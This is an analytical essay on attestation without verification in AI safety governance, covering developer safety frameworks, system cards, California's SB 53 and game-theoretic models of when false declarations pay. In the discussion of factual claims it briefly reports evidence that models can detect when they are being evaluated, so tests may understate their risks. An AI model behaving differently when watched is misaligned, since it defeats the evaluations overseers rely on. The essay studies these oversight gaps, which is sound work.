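# Attestation Without Verification in AI Safety Governance

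## What an attestation regime is

In an attestation regime, an organisation makes formal statements about its own conduct or products, and others rely on those statements, often without checking them. Customs declarations largely work this way, and so does much of AI safety governance. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities, report how each new model did in testing, and tell governments about risks and accidents. For the most part, no one outside the company is required to confirm that this information is accurate.

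On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's own safety rules committed it to new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance, so the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that when asked a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had run additional evaluations, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days afterwards, with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated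 Deep Think had been running on this newer, unannounced model all along. Google's statement about its additional evaluations may still have been true, but the Midas Project and others outside the company had no way to check it.

Sometimes the recipient is a government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers in California to periodically send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers submit the summaries through the secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know. It must also review the reports it receives of serious incidents, but it has no duty to check whether the risk summaries are right.

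### Terms

An *attestation* is a formal statement by a party about its own conduct, product or compliance, made so that others will rely on it. *Face-value acceptance* means treating that statement as true without checking it against independent evidence. *Verification* means comparing the statement with evidence that the party making it does not control. An *audit* is a structured verification by an independent party who has access to non-public material and signs a finding.

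ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the slightly different vocabulary that product testers and certifiers use. Anyone can issue an attestation, which is called a "declaration" if it comes from the party under examination and a "certification" if it comes from an independent third party. Most of what AI developers publish about safety is declaration in this sense.

The ISO/IEC scheme is useful on two further points. It places attestation at the end of a sequence, after someone has gathered evidence, reviewed it and decided that it meets the stated requirements. Someone who receives only the attestation sees the last step and has to assume the others. The scheme is also strict about hired help. If a company brings in a consultant to examine it and controls the consultant's work, the examination still counts as the company's own. A developer that mentions "external testing" has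 therefore told its readers rather little until they know who set the scope and who decided what to publish. (On audits ISO/IEC is looser. A company's internal audit can qualify, whereas the definition given above requires an independent auditor.)

In computer security, by contrast, attestation is a cryptographic proof. A chip signs a digest of the software loaded on a machine, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, and a remote party checks the signature. This sort of attestation is closer to verification because the remote party can check the software without relying on the claims of the machine's owner.

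### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of the statements appear in two kinds of document. One is the *safety framework*, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

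Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer first identifies the catastrophic risks that concern it, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk. It tests models against these thresholds, typically before release and sometimes during training. If a model gets close to a threshold, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it) and limits what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

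The thresholds leave much to judgement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic was left to decide how much help was significant. OpenAI's framework had two levels, "High", which required safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also required them during development. xAI and Magic relied more on numerical benchmark scores, while Cohere and NVIDIA focused largely on risks well short of catastrophe. METR's comparison covers what the companies wrote down, not whether they did it.

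A *system card* (some companies say "model card") is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It records what the developer did with that model, whereas the framework sets out in advance what the developer will do with any model. California lets developers use the system card to meet their legal duty to report on a new model at release.

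### The working parts

Any attestation regime has a declarant, a claim, a recipient, a sanction, and some route by which a falsehood comes to light.

The declarant in AI governance is nearly always a company. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The law places its duties on the company and does not name an officer who must sign.

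Who receives a statement affects whether its errors are likely to be noticed. A published system card reaches rivals, former employees and independent researchers, some of whom will know enough to notice a problem, while a confidential summary reaches only a few officials. The California Legislature's reason for the secrecy was that details of internal risks could threaten public safety if they got out. That seems right, but it also means fewer people might spot an error.

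The sanction is whatever the declarant stands to lose if someone shows the statement to be false. For a purely voluntary commitment, that may be little more than reputation. A law can add a *false-statement clause*, which forbids materially false or misleading declarations. *Material* means important enough to change what a reasonable reader would conclude or do. SB 53 has a false-statement clause, enforceable by a civil penalty.

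A false declaration can come to light when an employee talks, an outside researcher repeats a test, an accident exposes a risk that the developer had called remote, or the developer later publishes something inconsistent with its earlier statements, as Gallagher thinks happened with Deep Think. A false declaration's *detection probability* is the chance that someone both finds it and proves it false.

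Detection can also be very slow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, uses the tobacco industry as an example. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they funded privately pointed to the harm. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out, and the main settlement came in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Their example still matters for anyone who expects lawsuits to keep declarations honest, because litigation worked only after more than forty years.

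### Three kinds of claim

Developers make three kinds of statements, often in the same document: promises about future conduct, statements of fact about a model, and statements that they have complied with their own rules.

A promise, such as an undertaking to hold a model back until safeguards are ready, is neither true nor false when the developer makes it. ISO/IEC reserves "verification" for events that have already occurred and results that already exist. For claims about a future use, it uses "validation", a weaker check that confirms only that the claim is plausible. Similarly, an outsider can ask today whether a developer has the staff and internal authority to keep a safety promise, and can check later whether it did. By then, the developer may have changed the promise. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, which is sensible while knowledge of the risks is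 still growing, but also lets a company avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Readers can object to a change only if they know about it. A *silent revision* is a change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

Statements of fact are easier to check, at least in principle. In the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Someone with access to the models and the tests could repeat the evaluations. But a developer can report its results honestly and still be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, in which case the tests may understate the harm a model could do in ordinary use. Neither a penalty for lying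 nor an auditor who only reran the same tests would correct that error.

Whether a statement of compliance is true depends on what the rule means as well as on the facts. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classed as "High" for cybersecurity capability. In the introduction to its safety report, the company wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI's defence was that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions applied only to models that could also operate autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. More test results would not have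 settled the dispute, because it was about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had written and was also interpreting. Even an undisputed statement of compliance may convey little if the rule is weak.

### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, as reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
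- May 2024: sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks; METR counts four more that joined later.
- 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor approves SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: Illinois's governor signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first of the three state laws to require an independent annual audit.
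- 1 January 2028: the Illinois audit duty begins, a year after the act itself takes effect, by the dates in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Why governments began with declarations

Governments had decent reasons to start by asking companies to describe themselves. The most obvious is that frontier developers hold what Bommasani and colleagues call "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what could go wrong, and a regulator who wants that information has to get it from them.

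Another reason to require disclosure is that AI is changing quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that turn out not to work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. Compulsory disclosure is meant to address this by producing evidence now that later rules can draw on. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly argues that detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology, so lawmakers would do better to begin by requiring disclosure.

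Few public bodies have all the specialists, computing power and deep model access needed to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. A state that had insisted on checking every claim from the first day would probably have checked very few, or delayed releases while it hired staff.

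Gallagher thinks the results have been poor, but grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead and adds that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to pass anything at all. The California Legislature made much the same point more diplomatically. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough, so it made the reporting compulsory. This is a gain even without verification, because employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with what it has put in writing.

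None of these reasons supports relying on declarations alone. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary, and they called their approach "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 in the same terms, with companies trusted to disclose and government bodies empowered to verify. But the statute provides much less for verification than for disclosure. The Legislature adopted several of the report's principles as formal findings, almost word for word, but it dropped third-party evaluations from the report's list of key instruments of transparency, keeping whistleblower protections and public information sharing. SB 53 does require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but that description is itself a declaration.

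## When a false declaration pays

A false statement about a model usually gets the developer something, perhaps an earlier release or a saving on safeguards. Call that gain G. With probability p someone discovers the falsehood and proves it, in which case the developer loses the gain and also pays a fine, F. Otherwise it keeps G. If telling the truth brings neither gain nor loss, a developer that cares only about money will lie whenever

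(1 − p)G > pF.

Rearranging gives the detection probability at which lying stops paying:

p ≥ G / (G + F).

Suppose G is 10. A fine of 1 keeps the developer honest only if the detection probability p is at least 10/11, or about 91%. With a fine of 90, a detection probability of 10% is enough.

| Fine (gain = 10) | Detection probability needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
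| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

The top row describes a voluntary commitment with no penalty, if we ignore reputation for now. If someone discovers that the developer's declaration was false, the developer only gives back what it gained, so it has nothing to lose by making one.

Penalties and checks are substitutes in this calculation. A legislature that cannot afford many inspectors can raise the fine instead, and it has an obvious reason to prefer this, since writing a large fine into a statute costs almost nothing and inspectors need salaries. But a fixed fine deters less as the gain from a false declaration grows. If the gain rises from 10 to 1,000 while the fine stays at 90, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 10% to 92%. The same problem affects caps in fixed dollars, such as the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53.

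### Where a larger fine stops helping

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up stands to gain 10 from a lie and has only 15 in other assets, the largest fine that can affect its decision is 15. Deterring the lie then requires a 40% chance of detection, whether the statute sets the fine at 90 or 9,000. A fine is even less of a deterrent to a company that expects to run out of money anyway.

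Delay also weakens a fine, and in the tobacco case the delay lasted more than forty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, giving back 10 and paying a fine of 90 forty years from now costs about 14 in today's money. Deterring a false declaration then requires a detection probability of about 70%, compared with 10% if punishment is prompt.

The most serious gap is that G measures only what the company gains, not what others lose. A court can order an employer that understated wages to pay them, but no payment undoes a mass-casualty attack carried out using a model whose safeguards the developer exaggerated. Near the threshold, deterrence can also fail if a developer slightly underestimates its chance of being caught. With a fine of 90 and a true detection probability of 10%, a developer that thinks it is 8% will lie. It matters a great deal whether claims about safeguards are checked before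 anyone acts on them, because an early check can prevent the harm even when the penalty has failed to deter the lie.

### The inspection game

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but an inspector chooses how often to inspect and will adjust to what it expects people to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through an example from Munich's public transport, where a passenger can pay the fare or ride free and risk a fine.

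If the operator checks nobody, passengers stop paying and inspectors become worth hiring. If it checks everybody, everyone pays, the inspectors collect no fines, and the operator has a good reason to cut their numbers. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for the operator to check some passengers and for some passengers to dodge the fare. Neither side can then do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

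The proportions follow from making each side indifferent between its two choices. If the fare is 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 6, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 10% of passengers dodge. A dodger then expects to pay 5% of 60, which equals the fare, and each check brings in an average of 10% of 60, which equals its cost. In general, the inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine. This matches the earlier threshold, because the Munich fine includes both the fare the dodger saved and a penalty, so it corresponds to G + F.

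In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fare inspectors recovered only about half of their cost, though in equilibrium they should have broken even. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. Checks that look random to the operator may be predictable to the people with most reason to avoid them. A developer that knows which tests an evaluator will run is in a similar position to those fare dodgers.

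The game also suggests that legislators may not reduce offences by raising the fine. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that when offenders and inspectors try to outguess each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Heavier punishment deters offenders at first, but inspectors then find fewer offences and inspect less, and offences return to their earlier level. Munich's operator keeps the fines, so a higher fine makes checking worthwhile there even when few people dodge, but a regulator whose fines go to the state treasury lacks that incentive.

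One remedy is for the regulator to announce an inspection policy in advance and stick to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. If a false statement gains 10 and the fine is 90, a regulator that credibly promises to detect slightly more than 10% of false statements should receive none. If each inspection uncovers a lie only half the time, it must inspect a little over 20% of statements. But the regulator must keep paying for inspections that find nothing, and will eventually have to justify the expense.

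Inspectors also make mistakes. If an honest company faces a probability a of a false accusation that costs it L, the detection probability needed to deter a false declaration rises to (G + aL)/(G + F). With a gain of 10, a fine of 90 and a 5% chance of a false accusation costing 40, the threshold rises from 10% to 12%. The increase is small here but grows with the error rate. An inspector who accuses honest and dishonest companies equally often gives companies no reason to be honest.

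The timing of inspections also matters. Avenhaus considers a year-end inspection that is certain to expose any violation, while the gain from violating grows until detection. The annual inspection is enough to deter violations on its own if the penalty exceeds a full year's gain; otherwise, the inspector also needs interim checks. A developer can release several models in a year, so it may collect much of the gain from a false statement before an annual inspection.

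### Choosing which reports to check

An inspector with a limited budget can do better than checking reports at random. In Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a report's content determines whether anyone checks it.

Townsend starts with two parties, such as a firm and an outside investor. Only the firm knows how its project turned out, and showing the investor the true figure costs money. The two parties agree beforehand on what the firm will pay and when there will be a check. The payment must be the same for every outcome that won't be checked, because otherwise the firm would always claim the one with the smallest payment. A firm that wants to pay less than this fixed amount has to submit to a check.

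The result looks like ordinary debt. Suppose a firm owes 100. If it pays, the lender does not ask whether it earned 110 or 200. If it says it earned only 60 and cannot pay in full, the lender examines the books. A firm that earned 150 gains nothing by claiming 60, since the examination would reveal the truth. If earnings are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, the lender has to check only half the time. Insurance with a deductible works the same way. Small losses go unclaimed, and the insurer investigates the rest.

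The reports to check, then, are those that would relieve the party making them of a burden. In AI governance these are mostly the reassuring ones. A developer that announces that its model has reached a dangerous capability threshold takes on expensive safeguards, and a developer that reports a result just below the threshold avoids them. (A company might exaggerate a model's powers to impress investors, so the alarming report is not beyond suspicion either.)

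Townsend's scheme checks every low report, but he also found that checking a random selection can leave both parties better off. The reason is much the same as in the table above. If people stand to lose enough by being caught in a false report, the inspector can deter them without checking every report. His model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is roughly right for a bank balance but not for the capabilities of a frontier model.

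### Statements that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can check it and lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can still convey a broad category, though not the exact value, if the interests of the two sides are close enough.

Suppose a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants its trust in the model to equal that number, while the developer wants the regulator's trust to be 0.1 higher. If the regulator believed precise figures, the developer would add 0.1 to the true one. A regulator who expected this would stop taking the figures at face value, so precise reports aren't credible.

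Two broad reports can still be credible. The developer says "poor" if the true value is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above. The regulator sets its trust at the average of the values each word covers, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. The developer does better with "poor" below 0.3 and with "good" above it. Neither side gains by deviating, even though nobody checks the report.

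If the gap between what the two sides want shrinks to 0.05, three categories become possible. If it widens to 0.25, even two categories are impossible, and the regulator learns nothing. Google's assurance about Deep Think is a broad verdict without figures, which is the form one would expect cheap talk to take. How much it conveys depends on how far Google's idea of acceptable risk differs from the reader's, and an outsider can only guess at that difference.

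### What silence reveals

When its statements can be checked, a developer that cannot safely lie can still stay silent. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that, under the right conditions, silence will not help it.

His example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Rational buyers assume the worst consistent with what the seller has told them, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

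*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) credits the result to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, who published a version in the same year. Economists call it unravelling. The firm with the best product discloses first, to set itself apart. That makes the second-best firm look worse if it stays silent, so it discloses too, and so on down to the worst. If this always happened, governments would not need to require disclosure.

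In practice it often does not happen. Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind the basic result:

- Products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality.
- Sellers know the quality of their own products completely, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The seller is a monopolist, or competes in a market where firms do not react strategically to one another.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
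- Buyers are all alike.
- Buyers form rational expectations about products whose quality the seller does not disclose.
- Everyone knows the distribution of quality on the market.

All of this also depends on someone being able to check the disclosure afterwards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because it does not specify what "best" means. A developer's score on a named, repeatable test is more like the diamond's weight. The developer's assurance that a model is safe is closer to the boast, so a reader who treats it as a disclosure is relying on cheap talk.

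Several of the listed conditions also look doubtful for frontier AI. Safety has many dimensions, and developers do not know everything their models can do, which lets a developer with bad results conceal them. *Certification Design with Common Values*, citing work by Dye from 1985, explains that if some sellers really are uninformed about their products, those with poor products can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. When a system card omits a test, a reader cannot tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test.

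Compulsory disclosure does not necessarily solve this. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which it leads sellers to gather less information, because they need not report what they do not know. A drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings. A law that made AI developers disclose every dangerous-capability result could likewise discourage them from testing, unless it also required the tests.

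Sometimes a whole industry prefers silence. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where a manufacturer with a less harmful product may not advertise the fact because the comparison would draw attention to the harm all cigarettes do and reduce demand for every brand. A developer with unusually good safeguards could be in a similar position if explaining them meant explaining the harms they were meant to prevent.

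Unravelling also requires readers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose a piece of private information, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their judgements. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld accordingly, so their silence was apparently a sensible response to trusting receivers.

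A laboratory game differs greatly from a system card, whose readers include specialists. But the qualification about feedback seems important, because someone who reads a system card with a missing result will seldom learn later what the result was. Readers therefore have few chances to become more suspicious through experience.

Grossman suggested that when nobody can check a product's quality directly but buyers can observe whether it breaks down, the seller can offer a warranty. Buyers will then infer that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has a lower-quality product. This could work for everyday faults in AI products, but it is less suited to catastrophic harm, because a warranty is worth only what the company can pay and the damages could exceed its assets.

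### A test on Danish taxpayers

Tax returns are a good test of the basic calculation, because a return is an attestation and the gain from falsifying it is easy to measure. Employers and banks report some kinds of income directly to the tax authority, which can verify the taxpayer's figures against these independent reports. Other income, such as much of what self-employed people earn, appears only on the taxpayer's own return. If the model is right, people should cheat much more on the income that only they report.

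*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The experimenters thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the rest unaudited. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits measured how much people had evaded, and the letters changed how likely people thought it was that evasion would be detected.

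In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only around 2%. The breakdown suggests that Danish taxpayers mostly had little opportunity to cheat and that many cheated when they could, so the low overall rate is weak evidence that they are exceptionally honest.

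The comparison has two weaknesses. Auditors miss some hidden income, especially cash payments, so the true rate for self-reported income is probably above 37%. And nobody randomly assigned people to be employees or self-employed, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of people. The letters avoid the second problem because their recipients were chosen at random. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income and had no effect on income reported by third parties, as one would expect if a perceived threat of detection matters only where detection was previously in doubt.

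In AI governance, the closest equivalent of an employer's report would be a record that someone other than the developer sends to the regulator, such as a cloud provider's log of computing use. Most safety claims have no such record to check them against, much like a self-employed plumber's estimate of the year's cash jobs.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a lie as a single transaction between strangers, but a frontier developer expects to keep selling to its customers and dealing with its regulators for years. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examined how reputation can make firms keep their word without an outside enforcer. According to the summary of this mechanism in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of production,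 so they maintain quality for the sake of future profits.

In the formula, the loss of reputation adds to the fine. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 a year to a developer that discounts the future at 10% a year. All future trust is then worth 50. If a false declaration gains the developer 10 and the legal fine is only 1, including this loss lowers the detection probability needed to deter it from 91% to about 16%. This is probably the best argument for taking some voluntary commitments seriously.

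Reputation deters a false declaration only if someone discovers the lie and customers care about it. Dranove and Jin point out that even experienced buyers often cannot tell whether a defect caused a product to fail. With catastrophic risk, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and a customer who is happy with a coding model may not leave over a misleading paragraph on biological weapons. Reputation also deters less when a single release could decide who leads the market, because the gain G may then exceed the developer's expected losses.

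Repeated dealings with a regulator also change the incentives. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The two together earn most when the employee works and the employer does not inspect. In a single round this is unstable, for the same reason as in Munich. If they expect to meet again, however, the employer can offer light supervision and withdraw it after a breach, so the prospect of years of close inspection becomes part of the penalty. A regulator could treat developers the same way, but only if it had the capacity to inspect them closely after a breach.

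Finally, many people dislike lying. If lying feels as bad to someone as losing an amount m, the detection probability needed to keep them honest falls to (G − m)/(G + F), and if m exceeds G, they will be honest without any checks. The Danish taxpayers declared well over half of the income that only they reported, perhaps because some of them disliked lying this much, though fear of an audit could also explain it.

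However, people who dislike lying may still make inaccurate statements. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses senders who can lie but lose something by doing so. In the typical result, nearly every sender exaggerates somewhat, which misleads readers who don't know to adjust for it.

Inside a company, a researcher might feel bad about a misleading sentence but lack the final say on the text, while an executive benefits from an early release. The researcher can still make detection more likely by telling someone outside the company. But people can only feel bad about what they know, and the employee who signs off a system card may not know that a colleague left out a test.

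## Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

A penalty for false declarations works only if someone can prove that a declaration was false. This can be hard with a safety framework, even with all the evidence, because the company writes the rules it must follow, judges whether it has followed them and can change them.

### How developers run their own rules

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, staff test a new model, compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, assesses how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and may do so without the group, but OpenAI's board can reverse their decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier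 Safety Frameworks*, read twelve companies' frameworks and found that executives typically make the final decision. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made it.

The company also decides when to revise its framework. Anthropic lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A company may even rewrite its rules while a model is approaching a threshold, so that anyone relying on the old threshold loses it just before it would apply. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra came near a critical threshold for cyber capability.

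### Commitments that nobody can break

In July 2023 seven companies made several promises to the White House, including one to reward outsiders for finding weaknesses in their AI systems. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had been assessing the companies, thought the three had technically kept this promise. The wording was so loose that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. He counted OpenAI's programme, which excluded problems with its models altogether, as a failure, though the promise did not define which exclusions would breach it.

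More evidence does not help when people disagree about what counts as a breach, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex. In such cases, an auditor with full access to the company is not much better able to settle the dispute than someone relying on news reports.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since amended four times, contains commitments of both sorts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces or describes many such passages from the frameworks. In one, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether a report has appeared on time. Another applies if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe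 we have a significant lead".

If Anthropic continued development, an outsider trying to prove a breach would have to show that Anthropic believed it had a significant lead, that its evidence about competitors was clear, and that its argument about risk was weak. Anthropic judges all three itself, so outsiders could not distinguish a broken pledge from one that had never applied.

Companies sometimes replace a commitment that outsiders can check with one they can't. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Zhu found that xAI then replaced this with a commitment to decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security but no number. Anyone able to run MASK on the model could have checked whether xAI met the earlier criterion, but it wasn't demanding, because a model that lied 49% of the time would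 have passed. A developer that wants to look accountable can choose a precise threshold it is certain to meet.

Standards can also be hard to check because they depend on competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, so to check whether it applied, a reader needs to know what every other available model can do. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors had already created. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too.

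When a company makes a precise commitment, outsiders can show whether it has broken it. Stelling and colleagues reported that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also named six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had not done so. A company that makes only vague commitments avoids this kind of embarrassment. It also avoids some legal risk where the law fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, as California's does.

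### The White House commitments, scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) assesses how well companies kept the 2023 commitments. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024, making sixteen. The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, and scores every company 1 or 0 on each. A 1 means the researchers found enough evidence in the company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. They disregarded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

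The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 17% measures what companies disclosed, so it does not show that most of them leave their models open to theft. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke the commitment, kept it without describing how, or had little to protect.

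Security concerns probably do not fully explain why developers disclose so little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score above zero on weight protection, so a developer can apparently outline its precautions without revealing too much. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

High scores need the same caution, because all the evidence came from the companies. OpenAI's 83% means that it published suitable accounts of its conduct, which the researchers did not check against other evidence. Wang and colleagues considered this somewhat fair, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment. They also suggested that companies report after a set period, such as six months,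 on what they had done, particularly what they had changed because of the commitment.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

A company's promises are easier to establish from documents than its actions. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the results. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

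Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard behind these low scores comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A more telling comparison is with a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company was willing to put each of those provisions in writing, though carrying them out is harder.

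The audit scores are the most directly relevant to whether anyone checks the declarations. Internal audit here means a team inside the company that examines the work of the people who manage the risk and is independent of them.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
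| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA also scored 0% on internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve companies. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only whether staff had followed procedure.

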